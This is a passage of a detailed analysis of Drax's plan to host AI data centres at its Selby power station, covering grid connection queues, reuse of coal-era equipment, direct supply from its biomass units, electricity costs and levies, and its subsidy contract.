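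The timetable makes the search for customers fairly urgent. The largest AI sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and xAI's target of twelve months was unusually fast. Even if the partners matched xAI's pace, they would need to start major construction by about March 2027 to open by the end of March 2028. If Radiant keeps to its plan of signing customers first, it has only a few months left to sign them.

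If the search for a customer fails, the cheapest option is to wait, since the land and grid connection would still be there a year later. The developers could also build less, since "up to 100 MW" allows for a 30 MW first hall with more to follow. A bolder option would be to put up the building without chips and hope to find a customer, which would put roughly £800m at risk instead of £2.5bn. Drax said in its December 2025 trading update that any decision to develop a data centre would need a full assessment of the capital cost and the investment case, so it does not seem inclined to take that risk.

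A long delay would also hurt the later phases. If Radiant could not fill 100 MW, the partners would struggle to persuade banks that it could fill another 500 MW.

There is some reason for optimism. Sean cites a CNBC article that mentioned reports in October 2026 of Microsoft abandoning plans to be the anchor tenant of an Nscale data centre near London, because of delays in connecting it to the grid. This is third-hand, but if it is true, at least one very large customer wanted British capacity and withdrew for lack of a grid connection, which Drax already has. Microsoft would not necessarily want to move to Selby, though.

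### What happened to other British projects?

The Nscale case also shows that an impressive announcement can guarantee little. The site was apparently Loughton, part of Microsoft's pledge to invest $30bn (£22bn) in Britain over four years. The plan had a famous tenant, a chip order and government support, and *UK US tech partnership*, a summary of the pledges by the law firm Burges Salmon, called the site a flagship.

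Three other projects make useful comparisons. Google built a data centre for its own use at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire. The government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for researchers in Bristol. The American investment firm Blackstone plans a much larger data centre campus at Cambois in Northumberland, on land where the start-up Britishvolt had promised to build a £3.8bn battery factory before the company collapsed in 2023.

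| Project | Announced size and cost | Main user | Last clear milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Waltham Cross | $1bn; no capacity given | Google | Opened in September 2025 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | About 5 MW; £225m | Publicly funded researchers | Fully launched in July 2025 |
| Nscale, Loughton | 50 MW, rising to 90 MW; part of Microsoft's £22bn pledge | Microsoft, until its reported withdrawal | Grid delays reported in October 2026 |
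| Blackstone, Cambois | Up to ten buildings; £10bn | None named when the council approved it | Planning permission in March 2025 |
| Drax, Phase 1 | Up to 100 MW; £2.5bn | None named | Partnership announced in November 2026 |

The two completed projects are the two cheapest, and both had a user and funding before construction. Google announced the Waltham Cross building in January 2024 and opened it twenty months later, on land it had owned since 2020. It did not need to find a tenant or persuade a bank that one would pay. Isambard-AI is far smaller than Phase 1, but the government funded it and its users were already waiting.

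Four projects are too few to give a success rate, and the bigger ones have had less time. Blackstone's £10bn project may still be built. But in this small group, the size of the announced investment has almost no bearing on whether anyone will build, while a committed user and a working power supply seem to matter a great deal. Phase 1 has a better claim to power than Loughton did, but Loughton started with a stronger commitment from a user and then reportedly lost its tenant.

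## How does using the station's grid connection avoid the queue?

Drax already has power lines, transformers and a substation, so Phase 1 may not have to wait for new ones, a wait that can last seven years or more in Britain. However, Drax still needs the grid operator's approval before Phase 1 can draw 100 MW, because engineers designed the station's connection mainly to send power out rather than take it in.

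### How a data centre connects to the grid

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a publicly owned company, balances electricity supply and demand across Great Britain and handles applications to join the high-voltage network. National Grid Electricity Transmission owns that network's lines and substations in England and Wales. Ofgem, the energy regulator, sets the rules for both companies. Smaller users apply to their local network company, but data centres of 100 MW or more often apply to NESO.

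1. The developer tells NESO where it wants to connect, how much power it wants and when. It also has to show that it has rights to the land.
2. NESO and National Grid study what the new load would do to the network. They check, for instance, whether the lines could still serve everyone on a cold winter evening after a fault had knocked out a circuit.
3. NESO makes an offer, which gives a connection date and lists the works that have to come first. If the developer signs, it joins the connection queue. It normally has to put up financial security, so that other customers do not pay for works it later abandons.
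4. National Grid builds whatever is missing. This may be only a short cable and a new set of switches at the nearest substation. It may also include reinforcement, such as extra transformers or a new line many miles away.
5. NESO checks that the developer's equipment meets the technical rules, and the data centre starts to draw power.

Reinforcement usually takes the longest. A new line needs its own planning permission, and several projects may have to wait for the same line. *The New Race for Power*, a guide to the reforms by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes developers waiting seven or eight years. In *The UK needs to think differently about its electrical infrastructure*, Gwilliam writes of "waiting a decade for network reinforcement", though as Drax's director for the future of the power station he has a reason to give a high figure.

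Projects that will never be built make the wait for a grid connection longer. When engineers study a new application, they have to allow for the projects that signed earlier, including any whose developers have no money or customer. In its *Connect Update* (June 2026), the regulator Ofgem calls such projects "blockers" that hold up projects that are ready to build.

### How long is the queue?

On 7 December 2026, Ofgem counted 373 data centre projects in the queue, totalling 75.8 GW. That is about one and a half times the country's peak winter demand of 51.5 GW (Campbell, 2026, *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*, published by the campaign group Foxglove). Only 8.2 GW has a connection date by 2030.

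Other published totals differ. Nexithon Technologies put data centres at "more than 50 GW" in November. Ofgem gave about 73 GW in around 315 projects in its July consultation, while Bambridge (2026), in *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers*, reported at least 80 GW from an Ofgem statement issued at the same time. Some of the variation probably comes from deciding which applications are for data centres, since Ofgem refers to "identified" data centre projects. The December count is the newest, and the difference between 73 and 80 GW does not affect the argument about Drax.

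The queue for all large electricity users grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Britain has only about 2 GW of data centres connected, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026). Citing Ofgem's consultation, the same article reports that 40 projects of 500 MW or more account for 43% of the data centre capacity in the queue. The average project in the December count is about 200 MW, twice the size of Phase 1. The full Drax site, at more than 1 GW, would be among the largest projects.

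### What NESO and Ofgem changed

Until 2025, the queue followed what the law firm Hogan Lovells calls a "first to contract, first to connect" rule, so a developer who had signed early kept its place even if it was doing nothing. Under a reform called TM04+, which Ofgem approved in 2025, NESO reorders the queue and asks for better evidence that a project is ready and needed.

The reform cut the overall queue, most of which is power stations and batteries, from more than 700 GW to 283 GW, but it did not make connection dates reliable. According to Anthony at GridteamAI, in *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (2026), Ofgem reported in February 2026 that 210 of the 340 projects with supposedly protected dates, which were the furthest along, would have their date or connection point changed. A signed offer is therefore much less secure than a working connection.

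TM04+ also did less for electricity users than for generators. NESO can choose between wind, solar and storage projects using the government's plan for how much of each the country needs by 2030. The government has no such plan for data centres, and Ofgem said in June that there was still no mechanism for prioritising strategically important users.

So a second round of reform began, aimed at demand. On 6 November 2025 Ofgem set out its intentions and NESO asked the users in the queue for information, according to CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025). CMS also reported that in early 2026 Ofgem invited views on tougher financial tests for data centre developers, and on whether they should pay for and build their own grid access. In March the government consulted on using new legal powers to identify strategically important projects. Then on 29 July Ofgem proposed new requirements to stop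 speculative data centres tying up the network, according to Koopman's *Ofgem targets speculative AI data centres to free up Britain’s energy grid* (City AM, 2026). The requirements include a fee, which was still only a proposal in late November.

Ofgem is also working on ways to connect users sooner. Under a phased agreement, a data centre could start with a small supply while National Grid finished the wider works. Under a "non-firm" agreement, it would get an earlier connection date by accepting cuts to its supply when the network was under strain. Ofgem is considering compulsory cuts as a last resort, although Slaughter and May's *Market update on grid connections reform* warns that these would raise serious concerns for investors.

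Developers may also get more freedom to build their own high-voltage links. Ofgem found case studies from Ireland, where most customers already do this, of projects that finished about 11 months sooner and 20% more cheaply. It cautioned that the existing network might still need work before such a link could carry power. Saving 11 months would not close much of the gap between a new site and one that already has the link and the network behind it.

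### What Drax's 4 GW consists of

The same wires can carry power in either direction, but the right to send power (export) is separate from the right to draw it (import). A generator's export right is called Transmission Entry Capacity. A power station also needs to import some electricity to run pumps and fans before its generators can start, but far less than it exports.

A network that can take 1 GW away from a place cannot necessarily deliver 1 GW to it. When Drax exports, the lines carry its output to customers elsewhere, but a data centre there would need them to bring electricity to Selby from other power stations. How much they can carry depends on who else is generating and using power at the time. The difficult case for Phase 1 would be a windless winter evening when homes are using the most electricity, Drax's own units are off and the data centre needs its full supply.

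At other times a data centre would slightly reduce the amount of power the network has to carry. If the station were producing 2.6 GW and Phase 1 were using 100 MW, only 2.5 GW would have to leave the site, even though on paper Phase 1 would be buying its power from the grid. NESO cannot rely on this reduction, because Drax expects to run the biomass units much less from April 2027.

The 4 GW that Drax advertises is almost certainly export capacity, because it matches what the old coal station could produce. The station had six units of about 660 MW each, or 3.96 GW in all. Drax converted four of them to biomass, which provide today's 2.6 GW, and closed the last two coal units in 2023. Those two units had a combined capacity of about 1.32 GW, which accounts for the gap between 2.6 GW and 4 GW. Sean puts the gap at 1.4 GW and Drax puts it at 1.3 GW, but they differ only because of rounding.

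A 1.3 GW data centre would need a different right from the one that covers the grid connection's spare 1.3 GW.

Drax gives no figure for its import rights in its November statement, though this is probably the most useful number it could publish. A large coal station typically uses around 5% of its output to run its own equipment, which for Drax would have been about 200 MW at full load. Its own generators would have supplied most of this once they were running. If Drax nevertheless kept the right to import about that much, those rights might largely cover Phase 1. If it can import only enough to start a unit or two, NESO would treat most of Phase 1's 100 MW as new demand.

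### What could Phase 1 reuse?

Drax has not published an inventory of the coal-era equipment it wants to reuse, so the table shows what each kind of equipment normally does.

| Equipment | Its job at a coal unit | Its possible job in Phase 1 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Raise the generator's output to 400,000 volts, or bring grid power in to start the unit | Lower grid power to a voltage the data centre can use | Age and condition |
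| Substation bays (the switches that join a circuit to the network) | Connect the unit to the grid | Connect the data centre to the grid | National Grid normally controls them and may have other uses for them |
| Cooling towers, pumps and pipes | Carry away waste heat from the steam | Carry away heat from the chips | The data centre would need new pipework, and the biomass units may still use some of the equipment |

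The station's existing equipment should be large enough. Equipment that carried the output of one 660 MW unit could handle more than six times the load of Phase 1. The cooling system has even more spare capacity, because a coal unit of that size gives off roughly 800 MW of heat through its cooling water, compared with 100 MW from the data centre's chips.

The age of the transformers might be a problem. The two closed units date from the mid-1980s, so any original transformers are about forty years old, the age at which owners normally start planning replacements. A new large transformer can take two years or more to arrive, so a working old one is valuable, and a failure would be expensive for a tenant with thousands of idle chips. The two closed units should have separate sets of equipment, and one set could perhaps back up the other.

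The consultancy SLR's *Unlocking latent grid value* (2025) says old power station connections can work well for data centres, but that developers may have to redesign the electrical system. It mentions power quality, resilience and "fault level", the current that would flow through the equipment in a short circuit. A data centre has batteries that take over within a fraction of a second when the supply flickers. If all its halls switched to batteries at once, the grid would lose 100 MW of demand. SLR advises developers to study how these batteries interact with the grid's protective switches, a problem the coal station's designers never had to consider.

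In England and Wales, large users have traditionally received only lower-voltage connections, on the assumption that the network company would install the transformers. Ofgem and NESO are now working to offer them high-voltage connections too. A power station like Drax does not depend on that reform, because it already connects at high voltage and has its own transformers.

### What would have to change for 100 MW?

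Phase 1 may need more than 100 MW. Drax's stock market statement refers to "up to 100MW of compute capacity". If that excludes cooling and electrical losses, the total could be about 125 MW.

Drax's connection agreement with NESO, which sets out how much power the station may send to and draw from the grid, is the main document that has to change. According to SLR, using a generator's connection to supply a large user "will typically trigger a material change of use", which then requires a new application. SLR sells advice on such applications, but its reasoning is sound because the existing agreement is based on studies of a power station. NESO would have to make the offer, and National Grid would have to study the network and carry out any works. Ofgem writes the rules and can settle disputes over an offer, but it does not normally approve individual connections.

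Drax says it will manage the imported power. The data centre would then probably be a customer on Drax's private network, and Drax would be responsible to NESO for how the data centre draws power. Drax and the data centre would need a contract covering who bears the cost if the supply fails or NESO orders a cut in power. A tenant would want to see that contract before signing a lease.

Drax has disclosed little about its progress with the grid operator, NESO. It does not say in either November announcement whether it has submitted an application or received an offer, or whether NESO regards the change as an amendment or a new connection.

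The timetable could depend on whether Phase 1 fits within the station's existing import rights. NESO now takes applications in batches, and in June Ofgem expected the next window to open in the last quarter of 2026. If Drax has to apply in that window, the offer might not arrive until well into 2027, within a year of the planned opening. If NESO agrees that the existing rights cover Phase 1, the change could be much quicker.

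### Does Drax really bypass the queue?

Invezz's *Drax to convert Yorkshire power station into 1GW data centre* (2025) says the project would use existing connections "to avoid waiting times", and domain-b's *Drax Targets Data Centre Launch at Former Coal Site by 2027* calls reusing a power station "significantly faster" than starting from scratch. Both are probably right about the construction. If the transformers work and the local network can carry the load, Phase 1 doesn't need a new substation or a long power line, and building those takes most of the seven or eight years.

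They are less right about permission. Drax has to satisfy NESO like any other applicant, and a study could find that the network needs work before it can supply the data centre. Such work can be needed even at an old coal site. National Grid is extending its substation beside a former coal station at Didcot in Oxfordshire to connect data centres and batteries, according to the University of Oxford's *National Grid’s Didcot upgrade to connect data centres and battery storage* (2025). That upgrade is a bigger job than Phase 1 because it includes 650 MW of battery connections.

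Phase 1 has better odds than most projects of connecting without a long wait. It would draw 100 MW, a fortieth of the power that the connection once carried from the station to the grid, and Drax says the substation beside it is one of the largest in the country. If NESO found a problem that arose for only a few hours a year, the partners could accept a non-firm connection and cover those hours with batteries. Drax's offer can fairly be described as skipping most of the construction, but "bypassing the queue" will be accurate only if NESO lets Phase 1 connect without waiting behind other projects. Drax has not announced any such decision.

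The argument is also much stronger for 100 MW than for 1 GW. Drax intends to supply the later phases directly from its own generators and does not plan to request a gigawatt of imports.

### Is it fair to the projects that have waited?

A developer who joined the queue in 2023 with land, money and a customer could reasonably object that owning a power station might let Drax open a project in 2028 that it first described to investors in 2025. Drax did not create most of this advantage. The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board built the station and its grid links in the 1970s and 1980s, and the station was later privatised. Nexithon Technologies describes Drax as "renting out" its connection. On that view, Drax would collect a private rent on scarce capacity that the public paid for, while other companies waited for new lines.

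But leaving the equipment idle would not help most of those companies. A data centre waiting to connect in west London cannot use a transformer in Selby. If Drax uses the equipment, National Grid has one fewer substation to build, and its engineers and suppliers can work on other projects. Bill payers may benefit too, because more customers would share the cost of existing wires. Gwilliam makes a version of this argument when he calls existing infrastructure one of the country's "most under-used" assets.

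The reply seems convincing for a project like Phase 1, with one exception. If another user near Selby is waiting for the same local capacity, supplying Drax first could push that user back. NESO's study should show whether the local queue includes such a project. The case for reuse also doesn't settle who should receive the profit, so the government could support the project and still think that Drax should pay more for the advantage.

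Other developers besides Drax are also trying to avoid the electricity grid queue. Ofgem counted about 117 active cases of customers seeking gas network connections, ranging from first enquiries to formal applications. It thinks the main cause is data centres that want to generate their own power while they wait for a grid connection. Reusing a coal-era transformer is much less wasteful than generating power from gas on site.

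A connected generator such as Drax can generally keep its export capacity for as long as it pays the charges, even if it no longer uses all of it, but it cannot unilaterally convert that capacity into import rights. Network companies must not discriminate between customers, and some told Ofgem that they hesitate to discuss tailored solutions in case these look like favouritism. Ofgem believes they are allowed to adapt an offer to an applicant's needs. NESO could therefore give Phase 1 an early connection date because the equipment is there and the studies support it, but not simply because Drax was already connected.

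This would change if the government gave priority to strategic projects. Its proposals, and the faster grid access it offers under the Data Centre Covenant, could move some data centres ahead of others on grounds of national importance. If Drax qualified, it would have political priority as well as the station's grid connection, and developers behind it in the queue would have stronger grounds for complaint.

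## How would the power station supply the later phases?

From Phase 2, Drax wants to run a private cable from its own generators to the data centre. Over a year the station could make enough electricity to supply a steady 500 MW and still deliver what it has promised under its subsidy contract. Drax would find it harder to make that electricity cheap, or to spare it on the winter evenings when the rest of the country most needs the station.

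### What "behind the meter" means in practice

A power station normally sells the electricity that passes through the meters at its boundary with the public network. Behind-the-meter supply branches off before that point. At Drax, a cable would run from the generators to a new substation beside the data centre, where transformers would lower the voltage.

The station would then need meters on each generating unit, on the private cable and at the boundary. Britain's electricity market settles its accounts over half-hour periods. In half an hour, one unit running at its full 645 MW generates 322.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). If the data centre takes 250 MWh, the other 72.5 MWh goes to the grid. Drax would bill the data centre for its share, sell the rest on the market, and show the Low Carbon Contracts Company which of its output had earned subsidy.

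The data centre would still be connected to the grid after the cable was installed. As long as the generators stay connected to both, power flows to wherever people are using it. If the unit's output fell to 400 MW while the data centre still needed 500 MW, the missing 100 MW would come from the public network automatically. Drax could in theory isolate the generators and the data centre from the grid, but it would then have to match output to demand second by second with no outside help. Nothing in its plans suggests that it wants to do this.

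Drax's *Half Year Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) describe the product as "around-the-clock renewable power" sold under long-term power purchase agreements (PPAs). According to *The energy dividend*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, a PPA can give a data centre certainty about the price, volume and carbon intensity of its electricity.

Drax has not published a price, a volume or a length for its PPA. It has to arrange pellets and shipping well in advance, so it would probably want the data centre to pay for a minimum amount of power even if half the chips were idle. A long PPA could be awkward for the data centre company, because Radiant wants its customers to sign for five years. A fifteen-year PPA would commit the company to buying power for ten years after its first leases ended.

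### Is the generating capacity "underutilised"?

Gardiner says Drax can supply data centres by using "existing and underutilised generation capacity". The calculations below test this claim for steady loads of 500 MW and 1 GW.

| Use of the station | Energy in a year | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All 2.6 GW running without a break | 22.8 TWh | 100% |
| Subsidised output from April 2027 | About 6 TWh | 27% |
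| Subsidised output plus 500 MW (4.38 TWh) | 10.4 TWh | 46% |
| Subsidised output plus 1 GW (8.76 TWh) | 14.8 TWh | 65% |

After meeting the subsidy contract and supplying 500 MW, the station would have about 12.4 TWh of unused potential. With 1 GW it would have 8 TWh. (The last row is partly hypothetical, because the subsidy ends in March 2031 and Drax does not expect to pass 1 GW until later.)

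Argus Media's *Utility Drax outlook strong to 2031 on deal with UK gov* (2025) reports that the station's biomass output ranged from 11.5 to 14.1 TWh a year between 2019 and 2023. Phase 2 would need less than the station generated in the lowest of those years. A full gigawatt on top of the subsidised output would need slightly more than it generated in the highest, which looks demanding but possible.

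So Gardiner's claim is mostly about the future. In the first half of 2026 the station generated 7.0 TWh, about 62% of what its four units could have produced. The government says in a statement on the UK Parliament website that it runs "around two thirds of the time". The station will have a large amount of spare capacity from April 2027, when the subsidy stops covering output above 27%. Ministers chose that limit so that Drax would stop generating when wind and solar power are plentiful. "Underutilised" accurately describes the annual total, but the capacity will be idle because the government no longer wants to pay for it to run all year.

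The annual total also doesn't show when the station runs. The outline subsidy terms sent to MPs by the energy department's permanent secretary (Pocklington, 2025) cap subsidised output at 38% of the maximum in winter and 16% in summer. The winter allowance is about 4.3 TWh, enough to run all four units at full power for about 69 of the 182 days. If the data centre permanently took 500 MW, the remaining 2.1 GW could still produce the 4.3 TWh, but would need about 86 days. The grid would get the same energy over the winter but a fifth less power at the peak.

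If the 500 MW covers only the computers, cooling could raise the total load to around 625 MW. That is more than the subsidy contract would let Drax send to a data centre, so the grid would have to supply the rest.

### What happens when a unit stops?

A data centre with a steady 500 MW load would use more than three-quarters of one generating unit's output. Giving it its own unit would be simplest, but no steam plant runs all year. Engineers have to shut each unit for planned maintenance, and faults in the boiler, turbine or fuel system occasionally shut it without warning (a forced outage, or trip). At the end of July 2026, one of Drax's four units was out of service for a major overhaul that the company expected to finish in August.

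Drax does not publish a reliability figure for a data centre supply. If each unit can run 88% of the time, a data centre supplied by a single unit with no backup would be without power for about 44 days a year. Data centre operators often aim for 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes without power a year.

Having four units makes a complete loss of supply far less likely. If their failures were unrelated, all four would be out together for less than two hours a year. Drax would also avoid scheduling planned outages at the same time. However, the units share a site, a fuel supply and a substation, so one fire or equipment failure could stop several of them. A cold unit also takes many hours to start, so it can't provide instant backup.

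Whether the data centre needed the grid after a trip would depend on how many units were already running:

- On a cold evening with all four units at full output, the station makes 2,580 MW and exports 2,080 MW of it. If one unit trips, exports fall to 1,435 MW and the data centre keeps its 500 MW.
- On a windy July night, the data centre's unit may be the only one running. If it trips, the station has to import 500 MW immediately.

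In the July case, Drax would need the right to import 500 MW, and the network would have to be able to deliver it at short notice. NESO already keeps reserves for sudden losses larger than one Drax unit, so a trip alone would not threaten the national system. But if a summer fault kept the unit out for three weeks, the grid would have to supply a very large customer throughout. A backup connection therefore needs about as much network capacity as an ordinary one, even if the data centre rarely uses it.

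Drax could reduce this dependence by always keeping two units on. In summer each might run at around 250 MW, which is inefficient and probably close to the lowest steady output for such a unit. Drax could instead run them at higher output and sell the surplus, often at a loss, when solar power had already pushed prices down.

The data centre would still need its own protection against a failure on the site. Batteries would power the computers for the first few minutes while diesel generators started up. A 500 MW data centre would need 200 generators of 2.5 MW each, plus spares. A bank checking payments cannot wait for power to return, but some tenants might accept less backup, such as a company training a model, which can save its progress and resume after a power cut.

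Serious electrical faults can also last far longer than any battery or fuel tank could power a data centre. At Cruachan, Drax's pumped-storage station in Scotland, equipment belonging to the local network company failed in December 2025 and took two of the four units out of service. Drax expects the outage to continue into 2027. A data centre with both on-site generators and a grid connection would be better protected against such a failure than one that relied on either alone, as long as the two did not share a substation.

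### What would the electricity cost?

The government's subsidy price is the best public guide to the cost of generating from wood at Drax. In its case for the subsidy, reviewed by the competition regulator's Subsidy Advice Unit (2025), the energy department describes the agreed "strike price" as what Drax needs to cover its costs and earn an allowed return. Drax's *Low-carbon dispatchable CfD contract agreement* (2025) gives it as £109.90 per MWh in 2012 prices.

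Pocklington's letter converts an earlier price of £113 into £155 in 2023–24 money. On the same basis, the new price of £109.90 would be about £151. Drax's existing contract started at £100 in 2012 prices and now pays about £147. The same increase would bring the new price to a little over £160 by 2026–27.

That is about twice the market price. By July, Drax had sold power from its wood, hydro and gas plants at an average of £83 for 2026, £80 for 2027 and £70.50 for 2028, though it had sold very little for 2028. The Subsidy Advice Unit reports that the government expected the wood units to lose money without support.

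The strike price overstates the cost of extra electricity, though, because it spreads the station's staff, maintenance and other fixed costs over only 6 TWh a year. The Subsidy Advice Unit says generating 6 TWh takes about 3.3 million tonnes of pellets, or 0.55 tonnes per MWh. If a tonne costs £150 to £200 delivered to Selby, a reasonable assumption at recent prices, the fuel costs £83 to £110 per MWh, which is less than the strike price.

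What the data centre ought to pay depends on who covers the fixed costs. Taking the middle of that fuel range, three cases are possible:

| Who pays the fixed costs | Approximate price per MWh |
|---|---|
| The subsidy pays them all, and the data centre pays only for fuel | £95 |
| The data centre and the subsidised output share them evenly by energy | £135 |
| No subsidy, and a 500 MW data centre pays them alone | £185 |

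The £95 case would be profitable for Drax up to 2031, since any price above the cost of fuel adds to its income. But electricity users would then be paying almost all the upkeep of a station that also served a private customer, so ministers have good reason to look closely at the price before they consent to the supply.

The £185 case shows the problem after the subsidy ends in March 2031. Drax could lower the figure by closing units, selling power to the grid when prices were high, or selling more to the data centre. If the data centre took 1 GW, the same fixed costs would come to about £45 per MWh and the total to about £140. Phase 3 would therefore make Phase 2's electricity considerably cheaper, which gives Drax a financial reason to want the full gigawatt.

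Exchange rates add another risk. Drax plans to buy about 80% of its fuel from the United States, and the strike price fell from £113 to £109.90 per MWh between the outline terms and the signed contract because the pound had strengthened. In today's money, that is about £4.50 per MWh, or about £20m a year for a 500 MW data centre. Drax would bear this risk under a PPA with a fixed price in pounds, but the data centre would bear it if the price followed the cost of pellets.

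### Which charges would direct supply avoid?

A data centre comparing wood power at £135 with power from the grid would have to count more than the £80 wholesale price. British electricity bills also include the cost of running the network and of several government schemes, and most of these charges apply to power that a licensed supplier delivers over the public grid. The costs below are approximate recent rates for a large user with a steady load.

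| Charge | What it pays for | Cost per MWh | Could direct supply avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables Obligation | Subsidies for older wind, solar and biomass plants | £30–35 | Probably |
| Contracts for Difference levy | Subsidies for newer low-carbon plants, and for Drax from 2027 | £5–15 | Probably |
| Feed-in tariffs | Subsidies for small generators, mainly rooftop solar | £6–8 | Probably |
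| Capacity Market | Payments to power stations for being available in winter | £5–10 | Mostly |
| Balancing charges | NESO's cost of matching supply and demand | £10–15 | Mostly |
| Transmission charges | Pylons, cables and substations | A few pounds | Not much, if it keeps a backup connection |

Without transmission, these charges come to between £55 and £85 per MWh. Adding a wholesale price of £80, the data centre would pay between £135 and £165 per MWh for grid electricity. The average British industrial customer has recently paid more than £200, but that average includes many smaller firms that also pay for local networks.

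Direct supply at £135 would therefore cost about the same as grid power or slightly less. Nearly all of its advantage would come from the avoided charges, because the electricity itself costs more than the market price.

That advantage may not last. The Renewables Obligation is the biggest item in the table, and it starts to shrink in April 2027 as support for the oldest plants, including Drax's own, expires. By law, most of these levies fall on licensed suppliers. Small on-site sales can be exempt from needing a licence, but a 500 MW sale is not small, and Drax would have to establish which levies still applied to it. Ministers could also change the rules if many large data centres began to avoid the levies.

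Other electricity users would pay the costs that the data centre avoids. Most of the schemes have to raise a roughly fixed sum, so when one customer pays less, suppliers collect more from everyone else. A 500 MW data centre would avoid paying between £240m and £370m a year. Spread across the rest of Britain's consumption, this would add about £3 or £4 a year to a typical household's bill.

That is a loss to households if the data centre would otherwise have connected to the grid elsewhere in Britain, because they would miss out on its contribution. If it would have gone to France or not been built at all, they would be no worse off as far as these levies are concerned.

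### How direct supply has fared in the United States

American companies have already disputed the same question. In March 2024 Amazon bought a data centre campus for $650m from Talen Energy, the main owner of the neighbouring Susquehanna nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The campus was to take up to 960 MW directly from the station, which has a capacity of about 2.5 GW, nearly as much as Drax.

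The companies needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, to increase the direct supply from 300 MW to 480 MW. Two utilities, American Electric Power and Exelon, objected that the campus would still rely on the grid and that the arrangement could shift up to $140m a year in network costs to other customers. FERC rejected the increase by two votes to one in November 2024 and upheld its decision in April 2025.

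In June 2025 Talen and Amazon dropped behind-the-meter supply as their long-term plan. They signed a larger deal for up to 1,920 MW, delivered over the public network, which the data centres would pay to use. Amazon still got the nuclear power it wanted, so the dispute was mainly about the network charges.

FERC did not ban direct supply, however. In December 2025 it ruled that PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania and a dozen other states, lacked fair and clear rules for data centres at power stations, and ordered it to write some. A data centre could reserve and pay for a set amount of grid power, or accept a supply that PJM could interrupt. This seems a sensible way to treat Drax's backup connection as well. A data centre that wanted a guaranteed 500 MW from the grid would pay for 500 MW, even if it rarely used it. The American rules are still changing, and Nexithon Technologies reported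 in October 2026 that PJM had closed a fast-track route for data centres.

Texas has put more weight on reliability. A June 2025 state law requires large new users to get approval from state regulators before taking power directly from an existing power station. The regulators can require these users to cut their demand in an emergency so that the station's output goes to the grid.

Unlike Susquehanna, Drax will stand idle for most of the year from 2027, which helps its case. It could supply the data centre in those hours by burning more wood, about 2.4 million tonnes a year for 500 MW, without taking energy from the grid. Susquehanna is a nuclear station and runs nearly all the time, so any energy it sent to Amazon would have come off the grid. The same would be true of Drax in the hours when it would have been running at full output anyway.

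### Would there be less for everyone else?

The obvious objection to Phase 2 is that it would give a data centre 500 MW from a 2.6 GW station that electricity users will be paying to keep available for still, cold evenings. Drax's own arguments for the subsidy strengthen this objection. Drax (2025) said that power stations able to run "whatever the weather" would become more important for avoiding shortages and blackouts. It cited an estimate by the consultancy Baringa that the subsidy would save consumers £1.6bn to £3.1bn over four years, partly because Britain would need less capacity from other sources. The study, Baringa (2025), assumed that the subsidy would keep all four units open until March 2031.

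The government is also counting on those units. According to the Subsidy Advice Unit, ministers can buy 2.2 GW less in the Capacity Market for each winter from 2027–28 to 2030–31 because Drax will be available. The figure is below the units' full capacity of 2.6 GW because it allows for breakdowns. On the same basis, a 500 MW data centre would remove about 430 MW of dependable supply. Replacing it would cost roughly £26m a year at the 2025 main auction price of £60 per kilowatt a year. That is small compared with the avoided levies, but someone would have to build another plant or keep one open in time. The government justified the Drax subsidy by saying there were few alternatives before 2031.

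This objection to Phase 2 applies equally to any other 500 MW data centre, unless it comes with new generation or its operator agrees to use less power when supplies are tight. A data centre of that size in Essex would add just as much demand on a January evening as one in Selby. Running the cable behind the meter changes who pays which charges, but not the national balance of supply and demand.

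Drax replies that the project "can help protect UK energy security" and give the station a long-term future. This argument is weak for the years before 2031, when the subsidy will already be keeping the station open, but much stronger for the years after. If the station would otherwise close, keeping it open to supply a data centre is clearly better for the grid. Selling 500 MW to the data centre would leave 2.1 GW for everyone else, and selling 1 GW would leave about 1.6 GW.

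But that holds only if the PPA makes it worthwhile to keep all four units. A 500 MW customer needs one unit and some backup. Drax might decide to keep two and close the others, which would leave less than 800 MW for the grid at best. Drax has not said how many units it would keep after 2031. It is exploring new generation that would use the site's spare grid access. This could make up some of the difference, but Drax describes it as a long-term possibility.

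A condition like the one in Texas would deal with much of the problem. The data centre would have to cut its demand or switch to its own backup generators when NESO warned of a shortage, and Drax would send the 500 MW to the grid. Doing this for 50 hours a year would affect less than 1% of the data centre's running time. The partners have not said whether they would accept such a condition.

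## What does Drax gain, and what does its subsidy contract allow?

A data centre would give Drax a customer for its wood-fired electricity after 31 March 2031, when the power station's subsidy ends. Before then, Drax can ask to supply up to 500 MW to a data centre, but the government and the Low Carbon Contracts Company (LCCC) can refuse. Drax has not announced a request.

### How a Contract for Difference works

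A Contract for Difference (CfD) gives a generator an agreed price for its electricity, the strike price. The LCCC pays the generator the difference when the reference price, which represents the market, is below the strike price, and the generator pays the difference back when it is above. The LCCC collects the money for its payments from electricity suppliers, who pass the cost on to their customers.

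Drax's reference price is the price of a steady supply for a whole winter or summer, fixed before the season begins. The top-up on each megawatt-hour is therefore the same at every hour of the season, and Drax keeps any extra money it makes by selling power when prices are higher. The examples below use a strike price of £160 per megawatt-hour, roughly what Drax's new contract will pay in 2026–27 money.

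| Reference price for the season | Drax sells 1 MWh for | The LCCC pays | Drax ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | £80 | £80 | £160 |
| £80 | £120, on a cold evening | £80 | £200 |
| £80 | £50, on a windy night | £80 | £130 |
| £200 | £200 | Nothing; Drax pays back £40 | £160 |

If pellets cost about £95 per MWh, Drax makes money even on the windy night. It would still rather save its generation for the cold evening, because the contract limits how many megawatt-hours can receive the top-up.

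### The contract Drax signed

Drax signed the contract with the LCCC on 5 November 2025. It covers all four biomass units from April 2027 to March 2031. The price is £109.90 per MWh in 2012 prices and rises with consumer inflation. In its announcement, Drax put the volume at about 6 TWh a year and reported no significant changes from the outline terms of February 2025.

Some early reports gave the volume as 5 TWh, which is the minimum Drax has to generate each year under the outline terms Pocklington set out for MPs. The same terms allow it to earn subsidy on about 6 TWh a year.

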